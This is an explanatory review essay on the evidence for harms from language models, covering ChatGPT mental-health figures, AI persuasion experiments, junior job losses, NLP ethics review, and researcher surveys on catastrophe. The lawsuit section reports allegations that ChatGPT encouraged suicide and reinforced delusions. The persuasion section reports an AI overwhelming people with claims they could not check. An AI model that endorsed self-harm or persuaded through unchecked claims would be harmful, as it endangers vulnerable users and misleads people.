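Among roughly 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to about 1.2 million people a week showing signs of suicidal intent and 560,000 showing signs of psychosis or mania, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

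Rare conditions are hard to count accurately. In a hypothetical example, 500 in every million users have symptoms of psychosis or mania. A detector finds 400 of them and wrongly flags 0.03% of everyone else, which is about 300 people. The company would report 700 in a million, or 0.07%, even though three in seven of those users were false alarms. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own estimates and says they may change substantially as its methods improve.

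OpenAI's figures, even if they are accurate, don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, because they have no comparison group. People may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and some may get useful help from it. Outsiders also can't check the figures without access to the conversations.

The company also estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% in the areas it studied. Psychiatrists and psychologists who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of their ratings, and they judged the text of the replies without knowing how the users fared afterwards.

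Assigning vulnerable people to a harmful chatbot would be unethical, but a company could give a new safeguard to randomly chosen users first. With users' consent, independent researchers could then compare later crises among those with and without the safeguard. OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT in February 2026 allows a weaker comparison between people who had used it heavily and similar people who had used other models.

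### Lawsuits over deaths and psychosis

The best-known lawsuit is *Raine v. OpenAI*, which Matt and Maria Raine filed in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the claims include wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, which can make a company liable for a defective product even if the company was not careless. The parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son to take his own life and gave him instructions.

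OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company argues Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm. According to OpenAI, he also told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and that people he trusted had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response disturbing and said that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act. The full logs are under seal, so the public can't judge whether either side quotes them fairly.

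Both accounts could be partly true, since a teenager may already be at risk and a chatbot may still make things worse. The legal dispute therefore depends on how much ChatGPT contributed to the harm and whether OpenAI should have foreseen it. The conversation logs provide only part of the evidence needed to settle these questions.

Many more families and users have sued since then. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI in which plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or endorsed suicidal thoughts (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen cases, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). The judge approved the plaintiffs' legal team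 only in August, and the litigation could last for years.

Three more lawsuits followed in October. In two of them, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT psychologically manipulated them for months and caused their psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The third concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. His family says he asked ChatGPT about Stoicism, and alleges that over three months it led him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

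The family says police investigators found no history of mental illness and named these conversations as a contributing factor. If the police published such a finding, it would be stronger evidence than the complaint, but the investigators would still be inferring a cause from a single case.

The number of lawsuits can grow faster than the harm itself, because publicity and active law firms bring in more plaintiffs. Some claims are also weak. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* describes a man who alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors had already dropped the criminal case against her for lack of sufficient evidence.

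ChatGPT has so many users that some would die by suicide even if it had no effect on anyone. To find out whether it raises the risk, researchers could compare the chat histories of people who died with those of similar users who survived. OpenAI or a court would have to give them access to the chats, and they would also need medical records to account for earlier illness. Without such a study, the evidence that ChatGPT has contributed to deaths is serious but inconclusive.

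### Persuasion

The evidence that chatbots can change people's minds is much stronger, because researchers have tested this in large experiments. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. Several of its researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute.

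In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. A program then assigned them at random to a human, an AI arguing for the proposal, or an AI chatting about something unrelated. Participants did not know whether they were writing to a person. After a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again.

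The best human persuaders could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid research time.

| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement caused by the humans (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
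| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI that beat them and studied what it would have written in their place. Coaching may have helped slightly, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed.

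Speed seems to matter because it lets an AI make more claims. The debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and participants had almost no ability to tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some models were more accurate than the humans, so persuasive AI could also leave people better informed.

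In a separate experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give some of it to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased donations by 6.6 pence per person. The AI increased them by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much, though giving away part of a pound is an easy decision.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The canvassers' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

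The experiment is strong evidence that an AI can out-argue skilled people in a text chat, but weaker evidence that it could change an election. It measured shifts on an agreement scale rather than votes, and participants were paid to read long messages that a voter might delete. It also left out arguments between friends, who may be more persuasive than a well-informed stranger. To measure the effect on an election, researchers would need to assign voters in a real campaign to repeated AI conversations, human messages or no contact. They could then check turnout in public records and ask people how they voted.

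In 2021, Bowman worried about AI that did not yet exist, but part of the longer-term risk he described can now be measured. Nobody has yet shown that an AI persuasion campaign changed an election result, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to exchange messages with the public.

### Jobs for young workers

Mass job loss, too, has usually been classed as a longer-term risk. So far, the most closely watched evidence points to a narrower problem for people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) analysed payroll records from ADP, which pays workers on behalf of American employers. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model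 might take over.

Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. The researchers report a gap of 19%, meaning that employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

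The gap is relative, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. It arose mainly because employers hired fewer beginners. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%, so the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that these are descriptions, not estimates of AI's effect. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, suspects that remote work contributed to the decline in junior hiring. He points out in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that the decline seems to have started about six months before ChatGPT's release. New employees may be difficult to train remotely, and a New York Fed analysis found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that can be done remotely. It also found that AI did not explain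 the rise in unemployment among young workers.

The payroll data give some reasons to doubt that remote work fully explains the gap. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for remote work, and after they left out technology firms and computer jobs. It was also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task for them, and much less apparent where they use it to help with their own work. A shift to remote work would not obviously produce that pattern.

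Other results support the sceptics. Controlling for education shrinks the gap, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, though exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022. There is fairly strong evidence that junior hiring has weakened in these jobs, but the evidence that AI is responsible is only suggestive, and remote work may well account for part of the change.

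Graduate unemployment has not soared either. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) puts the rate for graduates aged 22 to 27 at a little over 5% and finds no "job apocalypse", although the gap between them and older graduates appears to be widening. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* concludes that AI is probably not behind the weak job market, noting that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are less likely to work in occupations exposed to AI.

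Both sets of findings can be right. A graduate who can't find a junior programming job and works in a restaurant instead doesn't count as unemployed, but still loses pay and experience. Unemployment figures could fail to show that harm for some time. But they are evidence against any claim that AI has already put graduates out of work on a large scale.

A more convincing study would compare similar people who differ only in their exposure to AI. *Graduating Into Disruption* (Orr, Tucker and Warren, 2026) moves toward this by measuring exposure through students' college subjects, using job patterns from before the technology spread. Researchers can also compare firms that adopt AI with firms that don't, but a growing firm may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire. If a large employer introduced AI tools to its offices in random order, researchers could see whether junior hiring fell first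 in the offices that got them early. They would still need wider data to find out whether the beginners who weren't hired got jobs elsewhere.

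## How the field built its ethics rules and what they capture

Ten years ago, NLP had almost no ethics rules and very little literature on ethics. In *The Social Impact of Natural Language Processing*, Hovy and Spruit (2016) searched the ACL Anthology for words beginning with "ethic" and got three results: a panel discussion, a book review, and a paper mostly about legal issues and dataset quality.

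The search missed some work. The ethics chairs of NAACL, the North American conference, later pointed out that French researchers had held a study day on ethics and NLP in 2014 and a workshop in 2015. A few papers had also looked at the situation of the crowdworkers who label data. But the field had no general discussion of ethics, mainly, Hovy and Spruit thought, because NLP research had rarely involved human subjects directly.

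To start one, they offered a set of terms, mostly from the ethics of technology.

| Term | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusion | A system works worse for people whose language was scarce in its training data | Lower accuracy on text by young people and ethnic minorities |
| Overgeneralization | A system treats a guess about a person as fact | A retirement greeting on someone's 30th birthday, or a wrong guess about their religion |
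| Bias confirmation | Wrong guesses or repeated findings strengthen a prejudice | A group seems abnormal because researchers keep finding its language hard to process |
| Overexposure | A topic gets so much attention that people overrate its importance | The "frantic public discussion on the dangers of AI" |
| Underexposure | Researchers neglect a language or group | No grammatically annotated text for 11 of the 31 commonest languages in a sample of tweets |
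| Dual use | People turn a tool to a purpose its makers did not intend | Software that identifies the authors of historic texts could also unmask dissidents |

Developers can reduce exclusion by rebalancing the training data, and reduce overgeneralization by letting a system give no answer when its confidence is low. Hovy and Spruit had no such remedy for dual use, which they thought the whole community would have to address.

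The table lists fear of AI as an example of a problem. Hovy and Spruit complained that people either dismissed AI or exaggerated its dangers, and they cited news coverage in which Bill Gates sided with Elon Musk's warnings. They thought discussion would be more constructive if practitioners led it, and described their paper as an attempt to "take back the initiative". Their own concern was social justice, meaning whether groups such as minorities get equal access to resources and a say in public life. The paper, which gave the field much of its ethical vocabulary, discussed catastrophe mainly as an exaggerated public fear.

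### The prison-term paper

ACL held workshops on ethics in NLP in 2017 and 2018. Tutorials and a conference track on ethics followed, according to *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature* (2021). None of these efforts gave reviewers guidance on handling a paper that seemed unethical.

At EMNLP 2019, Chen and colleagues presented a system that predicted the prison term for each charge against a defendant. They had trained it on real Chinese court cases. The paper started an argument about whether the conference should have published it. Leins, Lau and Baldwin (2020) used it as a test case in *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death*.

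Some of their objections concerned the data. Chen and colleagues had removed defendants' first names but left surnames and places, so a reader might still identify someone from a small town or an ethnic minority. The paper mentioned no ethical review or contact with the defendants. The dataset would still record any conviction that a court later overturned.

Leins and colleagues were also troubled by the system's intended use. They asked how much weight a judge should give its prediction, even if the judge only consulted it, and what unfairness the system had learned from past sentencing decisions. They suggested that perhaps algorithms should not be used at all in decisions about a person's freedom.

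Leins and colleagues acknowledged much of the case for the other side. The court records were public, Chen and colleagues had raised some ethical concerns about how people might apply the system, and other researchers had presented work on similar data at major conferences. The call for papers covered matters such as originality and double submission but not harm to people, so reviewers had no rule on harm to apply. Leins and colleagues were not sure that ACL should act as an ethical gatekeeper, or that it had the resources to do so.

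They favoured data statements, which describe whose language a dataset contains and who labelled it. A data statement might well have exposed the problems with the court records. But Leins and colleagues thought it would be little help with a model such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in stages during 2019 because it feared that people would use it to generate propaganda. The worry was about what the model could do, and a reader can learn little about that from a description of its training text.

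### A code and a committee

In March 2020, ACL adopted the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing in general. Its principles include avoiding harm, not discriminating and respecting privacy. Leins and colleagues noted that these principles are deliberately abstract. EMNLP 2020 was the first ACL conference to cite the code in its call for papers, and its organisers reserved the right to reject papers on ethical grounds.

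EMNLP's organisers recruited ethics chairs only after the ordinary reviews were finished. Bender (2024), one of NAACL 2021's two ethics chairs, recalls in a set of slides that NAACL had a much larger committee and more time to prepare. The chairs published guidance a month before the deadline, and authors could add a section on ethical considerations that didn't count towards the page limit.

Ordinary reviewers flagged papers in which they saw an ethical problem and gave a reason. The chairs discarded flags that seemed to be mistakes and sent each remaining paper to two committee members, neither of whom worked in the authors' country. Reviewers flagged 143 of the 1,797 submissions to the main track, or 8%, and 13 from two smaller tracks. The committee reviewed 113 papers. It included many that would be rejected for other reasons, because the chairs mainly wanted to teach authors.

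Thirty of the papers still had a good chance of acceptance. The ethics chairs recommended accepting 11 of these as they were, accepting 15 if the authors made changes, and rejecting four. The conference's programme chairs had the final say. *Takeaways @ NAACL 2021* (Hakkani-Tur, Zettlemoyer and Rumshisky, 2021) reports that the programme chairs accepted seven papers conditionally and later rejected one of them.

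Later conferences set up similar committees. These figures come from ACL's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*, a table that the chairs fill in themselves.

| Conference | Papers flagged | Papers reviewed | Conditional acceptance | Rejection on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | 15 | 15 | 8 | 6 |
| NAACL 2021 | 156 | 113 | 15 | 4 |
| ACL 2021 | 247 | 195 | 28 | 0 |
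| ACL 2024 | 391 | 56 | 51 | 4 |
| ACL 2025 | 262 | 154 | 36 | 10 |
| EACL 2026 (Europe) | 98 | 49 | 0 | 0 |

The figures are only roughly comparable. For example, NAACL's last two columns count recommendations, and the 51 papers for ACL 2024 include some with minor issues. The chair who supplied the zeros for EACL 2026 was not entirely sure of them, having met the programme chairs only after they had notified the authors. Still, committees have rarely tried to stop a paper and have much more often asked for changes, which fits the aim of teaching.

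Most of the problems they found were routine. At ACL 2021, 110 of the 195 papers fell into a few common categories, and the chairs used standard wording for them. NAACL's chairs identified emerging good practice in four areas: paying crowdworkers fairly, respecting websites' rules on data collection, describing race and gender carefully, and reporting energy use. Their form also had an open question about the technology's potential impact, where a reviewer could have raised a longer-term risk.

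### The Responsible NLP Checklist

NAACL 2022 made authors complete a new form, the Responsible NLP Checklist, which covers both ethics and reproducibility (whether other researchers could repeat the work). Earlier chairs had found that reviewers flagged papers inconsistently and too late, according to NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, and the organisers did not want ethics to be an afterthought. Authors now complete the checklist for every submission to ACL Rolling Review.

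Authors must say whether their paper describes its limitations and discusses any potential risks. Other questions cover datasets and code, experiments, human annotators and the use of AI assistants. Authors cite the relevant section of the paper for each "yes" and give a reason for each "no". Answering "no" is not grounds for rejection, but the organisers can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically leave out these citations and reasons.

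The guidance on risks gives disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, environmental impact, unfairness, privacy and security as examples. Authors may also write about job loss or loss of human control, but the list doesn't prompt them to.

Authors' answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist were private at first. In June 2025, ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that the completed forms would appear alongside accepted papers, at EMNLP that year and at later ACL conferences. The organisers hoped authors would think harder about their answers if anyone could read them.

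As of 2026, papers must include a section on limitations, but one on ethics is still optional. Reviewers must justify every ethics flag, and ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* warn them that flagging too many papers could delay valuable research. Submissions have grown much faster than the number of reviewers. Ethics review depends on ordinary reviewers noticing problems, so it is likely to suffer if they are short of time. ACL's executive has approved a new policy on sustainable reviewing, which applies from October 2026.

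It is unclear whether any of this has made research more responsible. *Who Annotates in NLP?*, a study of how papers from 2018 to 2025 report on their annotators, notes a lack of quantitative evidence that the checklist has improved practice. Some of the benefit may come through teaching. *Practising responsibility* (Nissim, Patti and Savoldi, 2025) describes a university course in which students choose published ethics statements and compare them with the checklist.

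### What ethics statements contain

An ethics statement is a passage where authors discuss the ethics of their work. In *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP*, Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,580 of them from the ACL Anthology in a corpus called EthiCon. They extracted 480 statements from 3,357 papers published in 2022 (14.3%) and 1,100 from 4,691 papers published in 2023 (23.4%).

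The true shares must be higher, because a program searched for headings such as "Ethics Statement" or "Ethical Considerations". It would have missed a section called "Broader Impact" and any discussion of ethics under "Limitations" or in the main text. Annotators read every passage it found, so few of the 1,580 are likely to be false matches. Part of the rise between the two years could also come from authors adopting standard headings.

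Many of the statements have little substance. The most common type is a disclaimer, such as a statement that the authors follow ACL's code or paid their annotators fairly. More than a third of the statements name no ethical issue. An appendix lists 576 such statements and attributes them all to 2023, but 576 is 36% of the whole corpus and 52% of the 2023 statements, so the figure probably covers both years. The concerns that authors named most often were bias, misuse and privacy, followed by misinformation, toxicity and environmental impact.

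Karamolegkou and colleagues also asked 200 people what worried them about language technology. About 59% were ordinary users and the rest were professionals or advanced users. When asked to rate bias and misinformation, the two groups were about equally concerned. But when they answered in their own words, ordinary users often raised concerns that hardly appear in the papers. About a quarter of them mentioned unemployment, compared with ten of the 1,580 ethics statements, or 0.6%. Some feared that people would lose control of AI systems, and one asked whether we would be unable to shut down large language models.

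The survey can't show what the public in any country thinks. It was small and went out through social media and mailing lists, most respondents were between 20 and 40, and nobody recorded where they lived. Some of the figures are also wrong. The paper reports that around 0.1% of professionals mentioned unemployment, which is impossible in a group of about 82.

The comparison between the survey and the papers is also uneven, because respondents were thinking about language technology as a whole, while an ethics statement normally covers one piece of work. Someone writing about Finnish grammar has no particular reason to discuss unemployment. Privacy and similar concerns came up more often among professionals in the survey than in the ethics statements, so what researchers write in a paper is weak evidence of what worries them. Surveys of their beliefs about catastrophe are better evidence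 of those worries.

### The EMNLP 2025 checklists

The checklists published with EMNLP 2025 papers allow a more direct test of the rules. In *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, Jinnath and Zhao (2026) analysed 73,922 answers, 23 from each of 3,214 accepted papers. They report that 44.9% of the justifications for "no" answers were poor, that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work, and that 6% of checklists contained contradictions. All three percentages need careful interpretation.

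The 44.9% failure rate is based on 2,074 justifications from the main conference, a small part of the 73,922 answers. Jinnath and Zhao used a program to count the words in each justification, and treated the 213 empty ones and the 721 with ten words or fewer as failures. But a short answer may be good. One of the paper's own examples of how to justify a "no", "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail the test. If only empty justifications count as failures, the rate is about 10%.

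The 53% comes from the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" It is a share of papers rather than authors, and seems to cover the 1,809 papers in the main conference. Only 223 "no" answers (about 12% of those papers) came with a justification box, and about 38 of those boxes were empty. Most of the rest of the 53% must have been "not applicable", which needs no justification. Jinnath and Zhao describe these authors as claiming that their work carries no risks, but the authors had only said that they did not discuss any.

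On the other hand, the "yes" answers may overstate what the papers discuss. Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors who said they had discussed risks referred to a limitations section that covered only technical details. *ConfReady* (2025) also notes that answers on such forms don't always match the papers. The share of papers that seriously discuss risks could therefore be lower than the remaining 47%.

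The abstract's figure of 6% for checklists that contradict themselves appears to be too low. A checklist contradicts itself if, for example, an author says that the work used no datasets or code and then says that the paper documents them. The detailed results give 281 of the 1,809 main-conference papers, or 15.5%, and 18.1% of those in Findings, which is about one in six overall. Errors in reading the forms are unlikely to explain the higher figure, because a manual check of 2,911 items found only three. Many of these contradictions are probably slips, and the form could prevent them by closing follow-up questions that don't apply, as Jinnath and Zhao recommend.

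The study is good evidence that many authors fill in the form carelessly, but much weaker evidence that half of them ignore real dangers.

### When "no risk" is the right answer

Jinnath and Zhao say that no author should dismiss the potential risks of their work. ACL is more lenient in its guidance. It expects many papers to be foundational research without any particular application, and encourages authors to discuss risks "if they see a path to any positive or negative applications".

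The lenient view is right for at least some papers. Suppose a researcher corrects the grammatical labels in a collection of medieval Icelandic sagas. She could write that language models may be biased, but readers would learn nothing about her work from that. If every author had to name a risk, the Anthology would fill up with such sentences, and readers would find it harder to spot the specific warnings. The minimum word count that Jinnath and Zhao propose could make this worse.

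However, authors are not always good judges of their own work. Hovy and Spruit give the example of author identification, which can be used to study old texts but also to find dissidents. Authors also have a reason to play down risks if they think reviewers might mark the paper down for them. Earlier research cited by Jinnath and Zhao found that papers with more "yes" answers on a previous checklist were more likely to be accepted, though this may be because better papers had more to report.

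Checklists could ask authors to explain each "not applicable" in a sentence, so that readers could tell a considered answer from a skipped question. To find out how often authors are right, researchers could give independent experts a random sample of papers without the checklists, ask them to name any plausible and specific harm, and compare their answers with the authors'.

Even with better answers, the checklist would miss some harms, because it covers one paper at a time. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, thousands of small improvements will have contributed, and each author could truthfully say that their own paper put nobody out of work. The checklist is much better suited to harms like a dataset that exposes people's names, where one group of researchers could have decided differently.

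### Who cites the field's ethics papers

Work on ethics has readers outside the field. Zhang (2025), in *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers*, compared citations of 21,104 papers from ACL, EMNLP and NAACL. GPT-4o assigned each paper to one of 25 topics. Zhang scored each topic by dividing the average number of citations for its papers by the average for all papers, so a score of 2 means twice as many citations as average.

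Papers on ethics, bias and fairness scored higher in policy documents than papers on any other topic. They scored above average in news and social media, below average in academic citations, and lowest in patents. Across the other topics, those that academics cited more tended to score higher in policy documents (a correlation of 0.60). Including ethics reduced the correlation to 0.25.

The policy result rests on little data. Zhang found only 1,223 citations in policy documents, or about one for every 17 papers, so a few popular ethics papers could have raised the average considerably. "Policy documents" include reports by think tanks and campaign groups as well as governments. A citation shows that someone writing about policy found a paper useful enough to mention, but not that the paper changed a law.

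## What NLP researchers believe and publish about longer-term risks

In the NLP Community Metasurvey, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) asked researchers about longer-term risks, which rarely appear in the researchers' ethics statements. They ran the survey online from May to June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT came out, and reported the results in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* The team included Bowman, who had criticised underclaiming the year before.

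### How the survey worked

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree with each of 32 opinionated statements. There was no neutral answer, and Michael and colleagues told people to take a side even if they had only a slight preference. Anyone unable to do so could call the question ill-posed, say they knew too little, or decline to answer. The percentages exclude these people, who made up less than a fifth of respondents on every statement.

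Respondents then guessed what share of active NLP authors would agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. Michael and colleagues took the midpoint of each band and averaged the guesses. They wanted to find opinions that researchers wrongly thought were common or rare.

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 58% | 56% |
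| Recent large models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| Automation could plausibly change society this century as much as the Industrial Revolution did | 73% | 57% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war | 36% | 37% |
| NLP research will have a good effect on the world overall | 87% | 71% |
| Governments should regulate NLP systems | 41% | 35% |
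| It is unethical to release a system that people can easily misuse | 59% | 57% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Private firms have too much influence on the field | 77% | 61% |

Researchers greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues had faith in scale and how many would reduce ethics to a problem of data and accuracy. Their guesses about colleagues' views on AGI were almost exactly right, and Michael and colleagues conclude that researchers knew the field was divided. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because people with no idea what their colleagues thought would tend to guess somewhere in the middle, and their average would be close to the truth on any question that split the field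 in half.

Respondents who agreed that AGI should be a priority did not necessarily fear it, since the statement mentions benefits as well as risks. Among all respondents, 23% thought a change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution was plausible but did not think AGI should be a priority.

The paper's text gives 74% for company influence, but its chart gives 77%. The chart is probably right, because 82% of academics and 58% of people in industry agreed, which averages to about 77% in this mostly academic sample. If half the respondents had worked in industry, the same rates of agreement would have given 70%.

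### What a 5% response can show

Michael and colleagues wanted to study people who had published at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 were in this group, or about 5% of the 6,323 people who qualified by their count.

Of the 327 respondents, 36% found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. For a random sample of that size, the margin of error would be about five percentage points either way. But these respondents were volunteers, and the margin of error doesn't account for how their views may differ from those of people who didn't take part.

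If all 327 took a side, about 118 found catastrophe plausible and 209 did not. The views of the other 5,996 authors are unknown. The true share for the field would be 1.9% if none of them found catastrophe plausible and 96.7% if all of them did.

Neither extreme is likely, but a small difference in people's willingness to answer could still change the result a lot. If only a quarter of the field, about 1,581 people, found catastrophe plausible, the survey would have produced its 36% if 7.5% of them had answered, compared with 4.4% of everyone else. If half the field found it plausible, response rates of 3.7% among them and 6.6% among everyone else would have given the same result. Researchers who find a subject important may well be more willing to spend 20 minutes on a survey about it, though this one also covered many other controversies.

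The survey overrepresented people in the United States, who made up 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL's members, and underrepresented the Asia-Pacific region, which had 8% of respondents and 26% of members. More than a third of respondents had heard about the survey on Twitter. Michael and colleagues also advertised it on the Chinese platform WeChat and wrote to many prolific authors in Asia, with little success. They decided against giving the few Asian respondents more weight because those respondents might not be typical of their region.

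The survey therefore can't establish that most of the field wanted to make AGI a priority, but it shows that close to 190 active authors did.

News coverage can easily omit such qualifications. The headline of an April 2023 *Fortune* article, *A.I. could lead to a ‘nuclear-level catastrophe’* (Bove, 2023), attributed that belief to "a third of researchers" and cited a Stanford report. The figure probably came from the Metasurvey, in which case the third consisted of about 118 NLP authors.

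### Who found catastrophe plausible

Women were more likely than men to find a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible, as were respondents who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP. In the longer first version of their paper, Michael and colleagues (2022) report that 46% of women and 53% of minority respondents held this view, compared with 36% of respondents overall. These figures imply that roughly a third of the respondents outside each group agreed.

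There were only 81 women and 85 minority respondents, so both shares have a margin of error of about 11 points, even before accounting for any skew in who volunteered. The groups may also overlap, since a woman could count herself as underrepresented in NLP. Michael and colleagues suggest that existing technology has harmed these groups disproportionately, which could make them doubt that anyone will manage a more dangerous technology well. They did not ask respondents for their reasons, so this is a guess. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that only people with little to fear from present systems worry about catastrophe.

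Worry and optimism also went together. According to Michael and colleagues, 23% of respondents expected NLP to do good overall and also found a nuclear-scale catastrophe plausible. Among the optimists, 32% found catastrophe plausible, compared with 60% of the pessimists. (32% of the 87% who were optimists would be 28% of the sample. The figure of 23% is probably lower because it counts people who gave no opinion on one of the statements.)

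A researcher can consistently hold both views. One may give catastrophe a 2% chance, call that plausible, and still expect the good effects to outweigh the bad. Another may think the danger is considerable but expect medical and scientific benefits large enough to justify it. The two would have given the same answers but would disagree about how carefully to proceed.

Concern about AGI also tended to accompany concern about other harms. Michael and colleagues looked for sets of opinions that varied together, and one of the sets combined making AGI a priority, objecting to easily misused systems, and worrying about the carbon footprint of large models. This pattern accounted for only 5.5% of the variation in answers, so it is a poor guide to any individual's views.

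### Objections to the wording

The statement about catastrophe drew many complaints. Some respondents thought "all-out nuclear war" was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. Michael and colleagues infer that the 36% agreement rate understates how many researchers seriously worry about AI's negative effects.

The word "plausible" could push the figure in the opposite direction. It can mean either possible or fairly likely, and someone who agreed in the weaker sense may hardly worry at all. There was also no neutral answer, so someone who only slightly leaned towards agreement counts towards the 36% as much as someone who was certain.

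People also had different events in mind. Some dismissed the statement because they thought nobody would let an AI launch nuclear weapons. Others thought that a system with a minor role, such as supplying one of several warning signals, could make a disastrous mistake during a tense international crisis. Still others objected that AI systems don't make decisions at all, since people choose the training data and decide where to use the result. A respondent could reject the statement for that reason and still expect the same disaster.

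Michael and colleagues did not define AGI in the survey. They told respondents to use whichever definition they thought the field should adopt, so two respondents who gave the same answer may have been thinking of quite different systems.

The question on regulation was similarly unclear. Michael and colleagues meant it as a weak claim, that governments should regulate NLP systems in some way. Respondents wanted to know whether it covered research as well as products, and whether general data privacy laws counted. The 41% who agreed may therefore be a poor guide to how many would accept a specific rule, such as one on chatbots in hospitals.

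Michael and colleagues tested the questions on about 26 people with varied views and changed some of the wording in response. They still describe the answers as something between sincere belief and signalling, because people may agree with a statement to show which side they are on. Their caution is fair for any question on AGI, because people in AI had for years used their views on it to signal allegiance.

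### Later surveys of AI researchers

The largest comparable polls come from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. Few of its respondents may be NLP specialists, so its results could differ from the Metasurvey's either because views changed over time or because the surveys reached different populations.

The polls asked when unaided machines would outperform people at every task. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022), the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2059. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, put the date at 2047, 13 years earlier than the final 2022 figure of 2060. But researchers in the same survey gave a 50% chance that all occupations could be fully automated only by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, since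 machines that do every task better than people should be able to do every job. It suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and that their answers depended partly on how the question was framed.

The results on catastrophe also depend on the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of those researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Across several versions of the question, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

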